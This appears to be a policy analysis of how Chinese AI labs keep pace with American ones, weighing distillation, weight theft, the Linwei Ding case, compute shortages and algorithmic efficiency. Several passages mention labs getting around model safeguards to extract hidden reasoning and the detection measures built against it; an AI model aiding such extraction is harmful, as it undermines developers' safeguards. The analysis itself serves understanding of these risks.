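American law doesn't clearly support the language of theft used in the memo and the bill. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) describes distillation of this kind as a breach of the companies' terms of service. The research group LawAI thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail under current law. Anthropic has asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

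Several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees was more specific, but it concerned R1 and came months before Anthropic's accusations. An article from Fudan University questions the accusers' motives. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to curb Chinese competitors, although the forum's stated agenda was safety research. The point about motives is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the labs did what Anthropic describes.

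### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation. ChinaTalk describes how it estimated what distillation is worth:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.
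3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The institute based this partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings of compute. Each is worth

13 / 4 = 3.25 months

and distillation is therefore worth

6.5 / 3.25 = 2 doublings, or 2 × 2 = 4 times the compute

On this estimate, China performs as if it had four times as many chips. This reduces the effective American advantage from 16 times to four and leaves a lead of 6.5 months, which is roughly consistent with the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured.

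The time a lab gains from doubling its compute depends on how fast AI advances. A lab with half the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once more chips and better methods have together doubled its effective compute. If each doubling took 3.25 months, effective compute would grow about 13-fold in a year. Aschenbrenner's figures in *Situational Awareness* imply at most tenfold growth a year, or at least 3.6 months per doubling.

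The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests faster growth. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls once someone has reached it. Depending on how the data are combined, that compute halves every 2.9 months or every two months. The table shows the lead that compute alone would produce at each rate. It includes a tenfold compute advantage because Fist and colleagues used that figure in August 2026.

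| Time per doubling | Lead with 10 times the compute | Lead with 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 2.9 months | 9.6 months | 11.6 months |
| 3.25 months | 10.8 months | 13.0 months |
| 3.6 months | 12.0 months | 14.4 months |

If the actual lag is seven months, distillation and everything else that helps China would have to account for between zero and about seven and a half months of the catch-up. The low end is probably too low, because MIRI's rates may already include the benefit of distillation. Models that reach an old level of capability with fewer resources often do so partly because they learned from stronger models.

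In a report for the same institute, Fist and colleagues write that a tenfold compute advantage produces a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. That would be 15 months for 3.3 doublings of compute, or 4.5 months per doubling, so distillation would be worth about three times the compute instead of four. The seven months came from "a US industry estimate", and the industry has an interest in a high number. Saif Khan told The Economist that without distillation China's lag of three to six months could almost double, which would make distillation worth between three and six months. He co-wrote the report, so his figure can't count as independent confirmation either.

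The R1 experiments are also an uncertain basis for the estimate. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could choose the best answers, while a lab that queries Claude gets less, which would make the estimate too high. But DeepSeek's student models were small, and small student models benefit less, as Fist and colleagues point out, which would make the estimate too low. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. This agrees with the institute's factor of four, but Epoch AI relied partly on the same experiments.

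The volume of distillation Anthropic reported in September was 11 times what it reported in February, yet China's lag showed no clear trend over the year. The American advantage in compute may have grown at the same time and cancelled the effect, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation. A lab may also get most of the benefit from the first few billion tokens.

The estimate is therefore better evidence that distillation can be worth months than it is for the specific figure of 6.5 months. According to CNAS, nobody has measured the effect directly because that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the labs have.

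### Distillation and other ways of following

ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only one of the advantages of being behind, which it collectively calls "drafting", a term from cycling. American labs pay high prices for the newest training data and for environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. The sellers often offer the same products to others months later for much less. If a follower waits and pays a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings on something else. It also hears which methods worked, and in the worst case it could steal them.

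ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American labs. If distillation accounts for 6.5 months of that roughly seven-month difference, only half a month is left for all the other advantages of following, although ChinaTalk considers them important. It also estimates that unreleased American models add two months to the true lag, which the 13 to 14 months don't seem to include. By ChinaTalk's own reasoning, China would probably be 15 months or more behind if it couldn't follow American labs.

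*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a part that China produces itself and a part that comes from the United States. The distinction matters most for what would happen if American labs slowed down. If the American part is large, a slowdown would also slow China, and the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear. The paper singles out distillation because it may be both important and relatively easy to stop.

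Distillation also couldn't replace the theft of weights in AI 2027, because a lab can only distill a model it can query, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. A follower that relies on distillation can stay a steady distance behind public models, but it would fall further behind the leader once the leader stopped releasing its best models.

### Examples or trial and error

In February 2026, Lambert accepted that Claude's answers help Chinese labs, but he did not consider them crucial and doubted that anyone could express the benefit in months. He gave two reasons. First, researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Second, the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute goes to generating the model's own attempts, and another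 model's answers can't replace them. Chinese labs therefore need good training systems of their own, and their publications show that they have them.

Supporters of the distillation theory also emphasise reinforcement learning, but they draw the opposite conclusion. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to it, up from 5% in early 2024. A Chinese lab that trains on the resulting model's answers gets some of the benefit without paying for that computing.

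Both sides can be right, because good examples make reinforcement learning cheaper without replacing it. GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup> ≈ 15%

If examples from a stronger model first raise the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes

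1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 81%

The lab then wastes far fewer attempts. But the advantage disappears for problems its own model already solves fairly often, and distillation doesn't help the lab build good environments or reliable checks. The amount of compute it saves therefore depends on how often a Chinese model gets stuck, which outsiders don't know.

A lab could also get its examples by collecting its own model's rare successes, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, using another Chinese lab's open model, or paying experts to write solutions, as American labs do. CNAS considers China's industry for such expert data underdeveloped and takes this as a sign that the labs depend on distillation. But the industry may be small because distillation has been cheaper. If so, it could grow if distillation became harder, which would make the long-term loss from a cutoff smaller than the Institute for Progress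 estimates.

Chinese labs' pattern of strengths fits the distillation theory but doesn't prove it. ChinaTalk points out that they have taken most from American models in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the frontier. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges focused on this skill, and Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. But CNAS warns that the same pattern would appear if Chinese labs put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

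Lambert wrote before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of September, so his scepticism applies better to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges than to Alibaba's 151 million. Even so, distillation is unlikely to explain most of Chinese progress. Chan told Congress that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called Moonshot's Kimi a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. OpenAI is one of the accusers, so Ball had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot.

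### ByteDance's ban and the autumn countermeasures

Zhang Yiming has banned ByteDance from distilling other companies' models, so it can't train on American models' outputs. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported one motive, his view that copying can't put a lab ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites The Information for a second, compatible motive, that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

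Zhang's technical argument is plausible but doesn't always hold. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A distilled model can therefore surpass the model it learned from, at least if it also learns from other sources and the original model doesn't improve in the meantime.

The American labs have made distillation harder. In August 2026, someone found a flaw that exposed the reasoning of American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close it. ChinaTalk reports that both companies now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag attempts to extract it. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. It also now charges for suspicious requests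 that Claude refuses.

Hindustan Times reports that these measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss just for publicity, so Anthropic probably does believe that distillation helps its competitors a great deal.

If distillers had been collecting 180 million messages in five months, a 90% cut would leave them 18 million, slightly more than Anthropic's entire February count, while a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Hidden reasoning protects mathematics better than coding, because developers have to see the code Claude writes and the actions it takes. A lab can test that code and train on whatever works.

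The countermeasures could eventually test the Institute for Progress estimate, which implies that without distillation the lag should grow from 6.5 months towards 13. But a lag can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. If the measures had cut Chinese labs off completely at the start of October, the lag could have grown by at most two months by early December, which is less than the usual disagreement between estimates. If Chinese labs advanced at half the American pace after the cutoff, the lag would take 13 months to double to 13 months, so the result would not be clear until late 2027. Labs can also keep using the data they have already collected.

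Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that the new defences were reportedly causing difficulties for DeepSeek. But the American government restricted the renting of chips abroad at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it. Comparing ByteDance with Alibaba might help, since both are large companies under the same chip rules, and Anthropic attributes the largest known distillation campaign to Alibaba. If ByteDance obeys its own ban and still keeps up, distillation is probably worth less than 6.5 months.

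## Did stolen weights or trade secrets play a part?

As of December 2026, no Chinese actor is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from around the start of October, Alper wrote that few thefts of model weights are known, and attributed none of them to China. The report covered letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. He warned that such a theft could wipe out the American lead, so he saw it as a future danger.

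AI 2027 sets its theft in February 2027, but many official texts from 2026 already describe China as stealing American AI, so a reader could easily conclude that the theft in the scenario has happened.

### What Washington calls stealing

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, has a part titled "What China Must Steal". The committee says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", which covers repairs to restricted chipmaking machines, orders that Chinese firms place with foreign chip factories through shell companies, smuggled chips, and distillation. None of the report's eight findings concerns stolen weights.

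Other texts do the same. A joint report by the same committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that Beijing is closing the gap with "stolen intelligence", meaning answers that Chinese labs collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. The Edge Singapore reports on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against imitation models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a joint warning from three American security agencies in September, which also concerned distillation. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's staff had "infiltrated" American models; OpenAI told the committee that they had got around the models' safeguards to extract reasoning. The Chinese embassy called the committee's claims groundless.

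These are different acts, and the evidence for them differs too.

| Act | What the Chinese side gets | Public evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A complete, working model | No known case |
| Trade-secret theft | Documents on how to build something | One conviction, for files from Google |
| Unauthorized distillation | Written answers to train on | Account data published by American labs |
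| Chip smuggling | Hardware, which somebody has paid for | Several indictments and a guilty plea |

A lab with smuggled chips still has to train its own model. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. If the charge is true, it helps explain where Chinese labs got their compute, but not where they got their methods. Weight theft, distillation and chip smuggling also call for different defences. A company can protect its weights by securing its servers and vetting its staff, but those measures don't stop distillers, who get access as customers, or smugglers, who don't need access to the lab.

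The committee admits that some of what it lists is plainly unlawful and some exploits gaps in the law. A broad word suits its aim of closing every route at once, but is less suitable for judging AI 2027, in which weight theft does something the other channels can't. The word is also somewhat ironic, since Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American labs are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

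### United States v. Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had moved to the United States in 2010, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022, he began uploading confidential files to his own Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described:

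- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems built around them
- its systems of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells
- a custom network card for its AI supercomputers
- the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models.

The material the former Google engineer took did not include a model's weights. A 2025 indictment mentions more than 1,000 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

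Ding wanted the files for business. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that refers to Google's computing platform and adds "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office while he promoted Zhisuan in China.

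In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

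Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Accounts written before August are out of date. The House Select Committee on China called the verdict the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but that conviction no longer stands. The ruling also creates a problem for the committee's proposal to treat distillation as industrial espionage and refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act. To convict on an espionage charge, prosecutors would have to prove that a lab's staff knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. They failed to prove this about Ding, even though he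 had later applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

No public evidence links Ding's files to a released Chinese model. His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material. The jury convicted him of stealing the files, which didn't require it to decide whether anyone had used them. A link to DeepSeek also looks unlikely, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips and designs for Google's TPUs would have been of little use to it. They would be more useful to a company that designs its own chips. The software for coordinating thousands of chips could have helped more companies, but DeepSeek has published a good deal of its own work on that problem.

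Ding's case is also the only known one of this kind in AI. There is no publicly known prosecution for passing secrets from OpenAI or Anthropic to a Chinese lab.

### How much could stay hidden?

Successful espionage can stay secret for years, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against theft than it looks. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the strongest case that theft already matters in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. He considers it beyond doubt that China is running espionage campaigns against American AI companies. He cites interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which lab employees joked that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did. Some insiders reportedly believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. OpenAI has also reported that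 a Chinese hacking group, SweetSpecter, has been trying since at least 2024 to breach the company through spear phishing, which uses messages written to deceive particular employees.

The phishing shows that someone in China wants access, but not that they got it. The insiders' beliefs are reported second-hand and anonymously, though insiders do know how good their employers' security is. Mahmood adds that security staff say their companies discourage them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, so a lab's silence is weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

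Mahmood is less careful about Ding, who he says collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, a claim the court's ruling doesn't support. He also argues that the steady lag of a few months is best explained by a cycle in which Chinese labs distil each new American model and then release their own. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the belief that states regularly steal weights, because a lab that received a copy of the best American model should have been able to match it at once, and most Chinese releases were four to eight months behind. The two claims are compatible only if the stolen weights stay with the intelligence services or the labs conceal what they have.

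A lab could conceal its use of stolen weights fairly easily. It couldn't publish them as its own open model, because the owner could download the file and compare it, but it could run the stolen model in private as a teacher. The lab would then have the model's full reasoning and the probability of every possible answer, neither of which a paying customer gets. From outside, the result would look like very good distillation. Other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 are some evidence against this for early 2025, but no comparable check exists for the models of 2026.

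The Ding case also shows how slowly such thefts can become public. Ding made his first upload in May 2022 and was first indicted 22 months later, in March 2024. If a theft that began in March 2025 took as long to surface, the public would not know about it until January 2027. A hacker abroad who used stolen passwords might never face trial.

Congress doesn't seem to have complete information either. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). Five months later, Khanna was still asking for basic data on attempted thefts. The government may know more than it publishes, since the joint House report of November has a classified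 annex.

### Why theft may not have been necessary

Chinese labs could get much of what they needed without breaking in, from published research, staff hired from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and American open-weight models such as Llama. Chan explained how Chinese labs had stayed close at a congressional hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He listed efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and "other factors", but not weight theft.

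Access to the closed models was also cheap. The House Select Committee on China describes a large grey market inside China in resold access to American models. One wholesaler, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million worth of requests a day. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for Claude offer access at a fraction of Anthropic's price and show 50,000 transactions.

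Stealing a released model would also have helped less than it seems, as Aschenbrenner argued about GPT-4. A lab that is six months behind and steals the best released model saves at most six months, only once, and then has to learn to improve a model it did not build. Distillation may help about as much, if the Institute for Progress is right, and a lab can repeat it with every new American release.

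Breaking into a company's servers is riskier than distillation because it is a crime and could bring sanctions, while distillers mostly break terms of service. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, since American courts can rarely reach a state's hackers, and Ding's sentence was far below what prosecutors wanted. If Chinese actors really haven't stolen the weights, the reason is more likely that they had little need of them or couldn't get in than that they feared punishment.

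### When theft would pay more

This reasoning holds only while the best models are on sale, and in 2026 some of the best American ones, such as Mythos Preview, were out of reach for a time. On 12 June, the American administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). It had lifted its controls on them by mid-July, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The American labs' new defences against distillation also weaken this reasoning, because they make the legal and half-legal routes less productive.

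Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from late February 2026, and scaling01 expected no Chinese model to match it before about March 2027. If that forecast is right, a thief who copied the model on the first day would have gained about a year, twice the gain from stealing a public model from a lab with a six-month lead. In hacking, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview by August 2026, so the gain there would have been only about half a year.

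Stolen weights would matter more once a model can speed up AI research. In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so a lab that stole such a model would make 18 months' worth of its usual progress in six. It wouldn't need to release the model or even mention it.

A lab still needs chips to benefit from a stolen model. To speed up research, it has to run many copies at once and test the ideas they produce, which takes compute that DeepCent is short of in the scenario. A stolen model of this kind is therefore less useful to China if it has fewer chips.

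## Can better algorithms make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

A lab without enough chips can't make full use of stolen weights, and it may not be able to make full use of its own ideas. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought that labs probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by getting more out of each chip, though he didn't rule it out.

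Ho argues that more efficient algorithms narrow the gap only if they help the lab with less compute more than its rival, because a method that both adopt leaves the rival ten times ahead. To catch up, the lab with less compute would need methods ten times as efficient as its rival's and would have to stop the rival from copying them.

A lab could get such an advantage by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or distilling the leader's models. Ho thinks only distillation clearly favours the follower. He expects invention to favour the leader, if anyone.

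### Testing ideas takes chips

Small tests of a new method can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes that look good in small models fail in large ones, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Labs therefore use most of their research compute for experiments. Experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

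MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more on experiments than on final training runs, as Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Ho infers that a follower can't skip most of the research by copying, because otherwise these two labs would have little reason to run so many experiments.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) is more optimistic about labs with few chips. He listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in the original papers used. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Barnett concluded that American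 export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

His method doesn't count failed experiments, later tests at large scale or anything closed labs keep secret. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and he expects the median innovation to require about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But that would be only 2% of the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent company in early 2025.

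Barnett and Ho can both be right. A lab needs few chips to try out new ideas, but many to learn which promising ones still work in a frontier model. A Chinese lab can therefore keep inventing good methods, while an American lab with ten times the compute can test more methods at full size.

### Copying goes both ways

A follower that copies a method avoids some of the failed experiments but still has to train its own model. Ho assumes that this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Leaders also copy methods quickly. Ho heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had rebuilt OpenAI's method for reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

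For a sense of scale, Ho cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technologies raised their research spending by 10%. He admits that market value isn't a measure of AI capability, but an effect of this size doesn't suggest that copying could offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

ChinaTalk uses Ho's argument to reject efficiency as the explanation for China's short lag, and adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Barnett's list of 17 innovations in DeepSeek's V3 also suggests this, since DeepSeek had developed only five of them. He thinks even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work.

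### Why catching up costs less than leading

A follower benefits from general progress in methods even without an advantage over its rivals. Researchers express this progress as the factor by which the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author is Ho, estimated a factor of about 3 for training on text between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated about 6. Ho's personal guess for 2026, which includes reinforcement learning, is 10.

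MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 covers only catching up to a known level, which should be faster because the follower knows the goal is achievable and can use distillation. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well an older method would have performed with today's compute.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on the compute for a new model in January, and methods improve sixfold a year. By the following January, the same capability costs about $17 million. After six months, the cost has fallen by a factor of

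√6 ≈ 2.4

because two equal half-year steps have to multiply to six. A follower that reaches the same level in July therefore pays a little over $40 million. If it has only a tenth of the leader's compute, it is still about four times short. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Cheaper after six months | Shortage that remains, from tenfold | Time until the level costs a tenth |
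|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (1.5–64) | 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2–50) | 2.4 times | 4.1 times | 15 months |
| Ho's guess | 10 (2–50) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 7.7 times | 1.3 times | 7 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, as the ranges show. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took, and the benchmarks change too quickly to follow for long. MIRI's result also varies by level of capability, from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In a discussion of MIRI's post, one critic objected that the high numbers came from comparisons with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used an unusual amount of compute. MIRI repeated the analysis without them and still got a median of 16 and a mean of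 44, and the critic withdrew the objection.

The critic still thought the estimate was too high, because newer models are trained more for known tests and use more compute when they answer. Even so, the two sides' forecasts were similar. The critic expected the compute needed to reach one level to fall about 13-fold by September 2026, and MIRI's author considered that quite likely. MIRI's overall guess was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

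The follower doesn't have to wait for better methods alone, because its stock of chips grows too. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar rate, fourfold, for Anthropic's spending on compute. If both labs' compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve sixfold, their effective compute grows 27-fold. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute then reaches the leader's present level after

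12 × log 10 / log 27 ≈ 8.4 months

If methods improve threefold a year, making up a tenfold shortage of compute takes 10.6 months. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes 7.3 months. A tenfold shortage therefore implies a lag of roughly seven to 11 months, even if the follower's methods are no better than the leader's. This assumes that Chinese labs' compute grows as fast as American labs', which export controls are meant to prevent.

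Most estimates of China's actual lag are between four and eight months. At the 27-fold rate, a Chinese lab would need to be only about 1.5 times as efficient as its American rival to keep a lag of seven months. Distillation alone could explain that efficiency advantage. Better methods would have to make up for the whole tenfold shortage for China to take the lead, but not for it to stay close.

### Gains that grow with scale

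The calculation assumes that a new method saves every lab the same proportion of its compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

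Most other innovations did not depend on scale in this way. When Gundlach and his co-authors removed several post-2017 improvements from a Transformer, the loss in efficiency was about the same at every size they tested. At small scale, all the innovations they reviewed combined to improve training efficiency by a factor of less than 100, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

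They attribute most of the difference to scale. Extrapolated to the larger models of 2023, their results imply a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with less.

This is weaker evidence against Chinese labs than it seems. The study's small scale is around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, while DeepSeek used over 10<sup>24</sup> to train V3. Chinese labs also already use Transformers, so the finding matters mainly for the next design whose advantage grows with compute. In the experiments, 30 times as much compute made the Transformer's advantage about four times as large. If the next design followed the same pattern, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain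 about 2.6 times less from it. Such a lab might also overlook the design, because small tests would barely show its advantage.

The extrapolation is doubtful. Gundlach and his co-authors used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per experiment and drew conclusions about models trained with up to 100,000 times more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested data on published models for effects of scale and found them negligible. Ho now gives Gundlach's new result considerable weight, but doesn't want to rely on a single paper.

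Better training data could explain much of the progress instead. At tenfold progress a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, a gap that is hard to explain by differences in design. Ho also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If data matters most, a small computing budget is less of a handicap in itself. But good data is expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

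### The case for labs with fewer chips

A shortage of compute may also make researchers more inventive. Ho grants that it pushes labs towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a richer lab may prefer a proven method because a failed run would cost it much more. Barnett expects researchers with fewer chips to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. DeepSeek's work on attention and on slow connections between chips fits this description.

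A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that a shortage of compute leads researchers to hand-tune details that have no lasting value, and that without cheap compute they would never do the trial and error behind most discoveries. DeepSeek is a counterexample, since other Chinese labs have adopted its sparse attention.

Ho's evidence is that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. He concedes that those companies may not have needed much compute for these ideas. Google's researchers, for example, trained all the models for the Transformer paper on one machine with eight chips. The Transformer may have come from Google more because of whom the company employed than because of how much compute they had. Ho thinks money matters in hiring too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic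 earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A single breakthrough could help more than years of incremental efficiency gains. Epoch AI has estimated that moving to reasoning models improved results on some tests as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have. That would offset a tenfold shortage if the lab with less compute were the only one with the method. New methods also cost little at first, as Amodei argued about R1.

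But a Chinese lab would have to make the discovery first and then keep it secret, which DeepSeek has not tried to do with its methods. Even OpenAI, which tried, kept its advantage in reasoning for only a few months. A breakthrough of this size could put a Chinese lab ahead for a while, but the lab would need another breakthrough to stay ahead.

Chinese labs may also not need to reach the frontier, because many customers want a cheap model that is good enough for a particular task. On OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many companies' models, several of the most popular models are Chinese. Ho warns that this exaggerates their popularity, because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

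The same applies to some dangerous abilities. A model that can break into a company's network is a threat even if five better models exist. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that abilities that appear at the frontier will be widely available within a year. For commerce and many risks, efficient methods may therefore matter more than China's exact lag. They matter less in a scenario like AI 2027, where whoever first has a model that can automate AI research gains the advantage.

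### What changes if AI speeds up AI research?

The calculations so far assume that both labs improve at the same pace. Suppose instead that the leader starts working three times as fast because its models do part of the research, while a follower six months behind keeps its old pace.

| Time since the speed-up | Ordinary lag | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
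| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 30 months |

For the first six months, the ordinary lag doesn't change, because the follower is still repeating progress the leader made at the old pace. Someone who measured only this lag would miss that the leader had already made 18 months' worth of progress.

The follower may also speed up threefold six months later, once its own models are good enough. It would then still be six months behind, but that gap would equal 18 months of progress at the old pace, the same effect as in AI 2027.

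The evidence for such a speed-up in 2026 is real but hard to interpret. Cunningham and his co-authors collected several signs of it:

- Technical workers whom METR surveyed said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the gain from Mythos Preview at about four times.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
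- In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that goes to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

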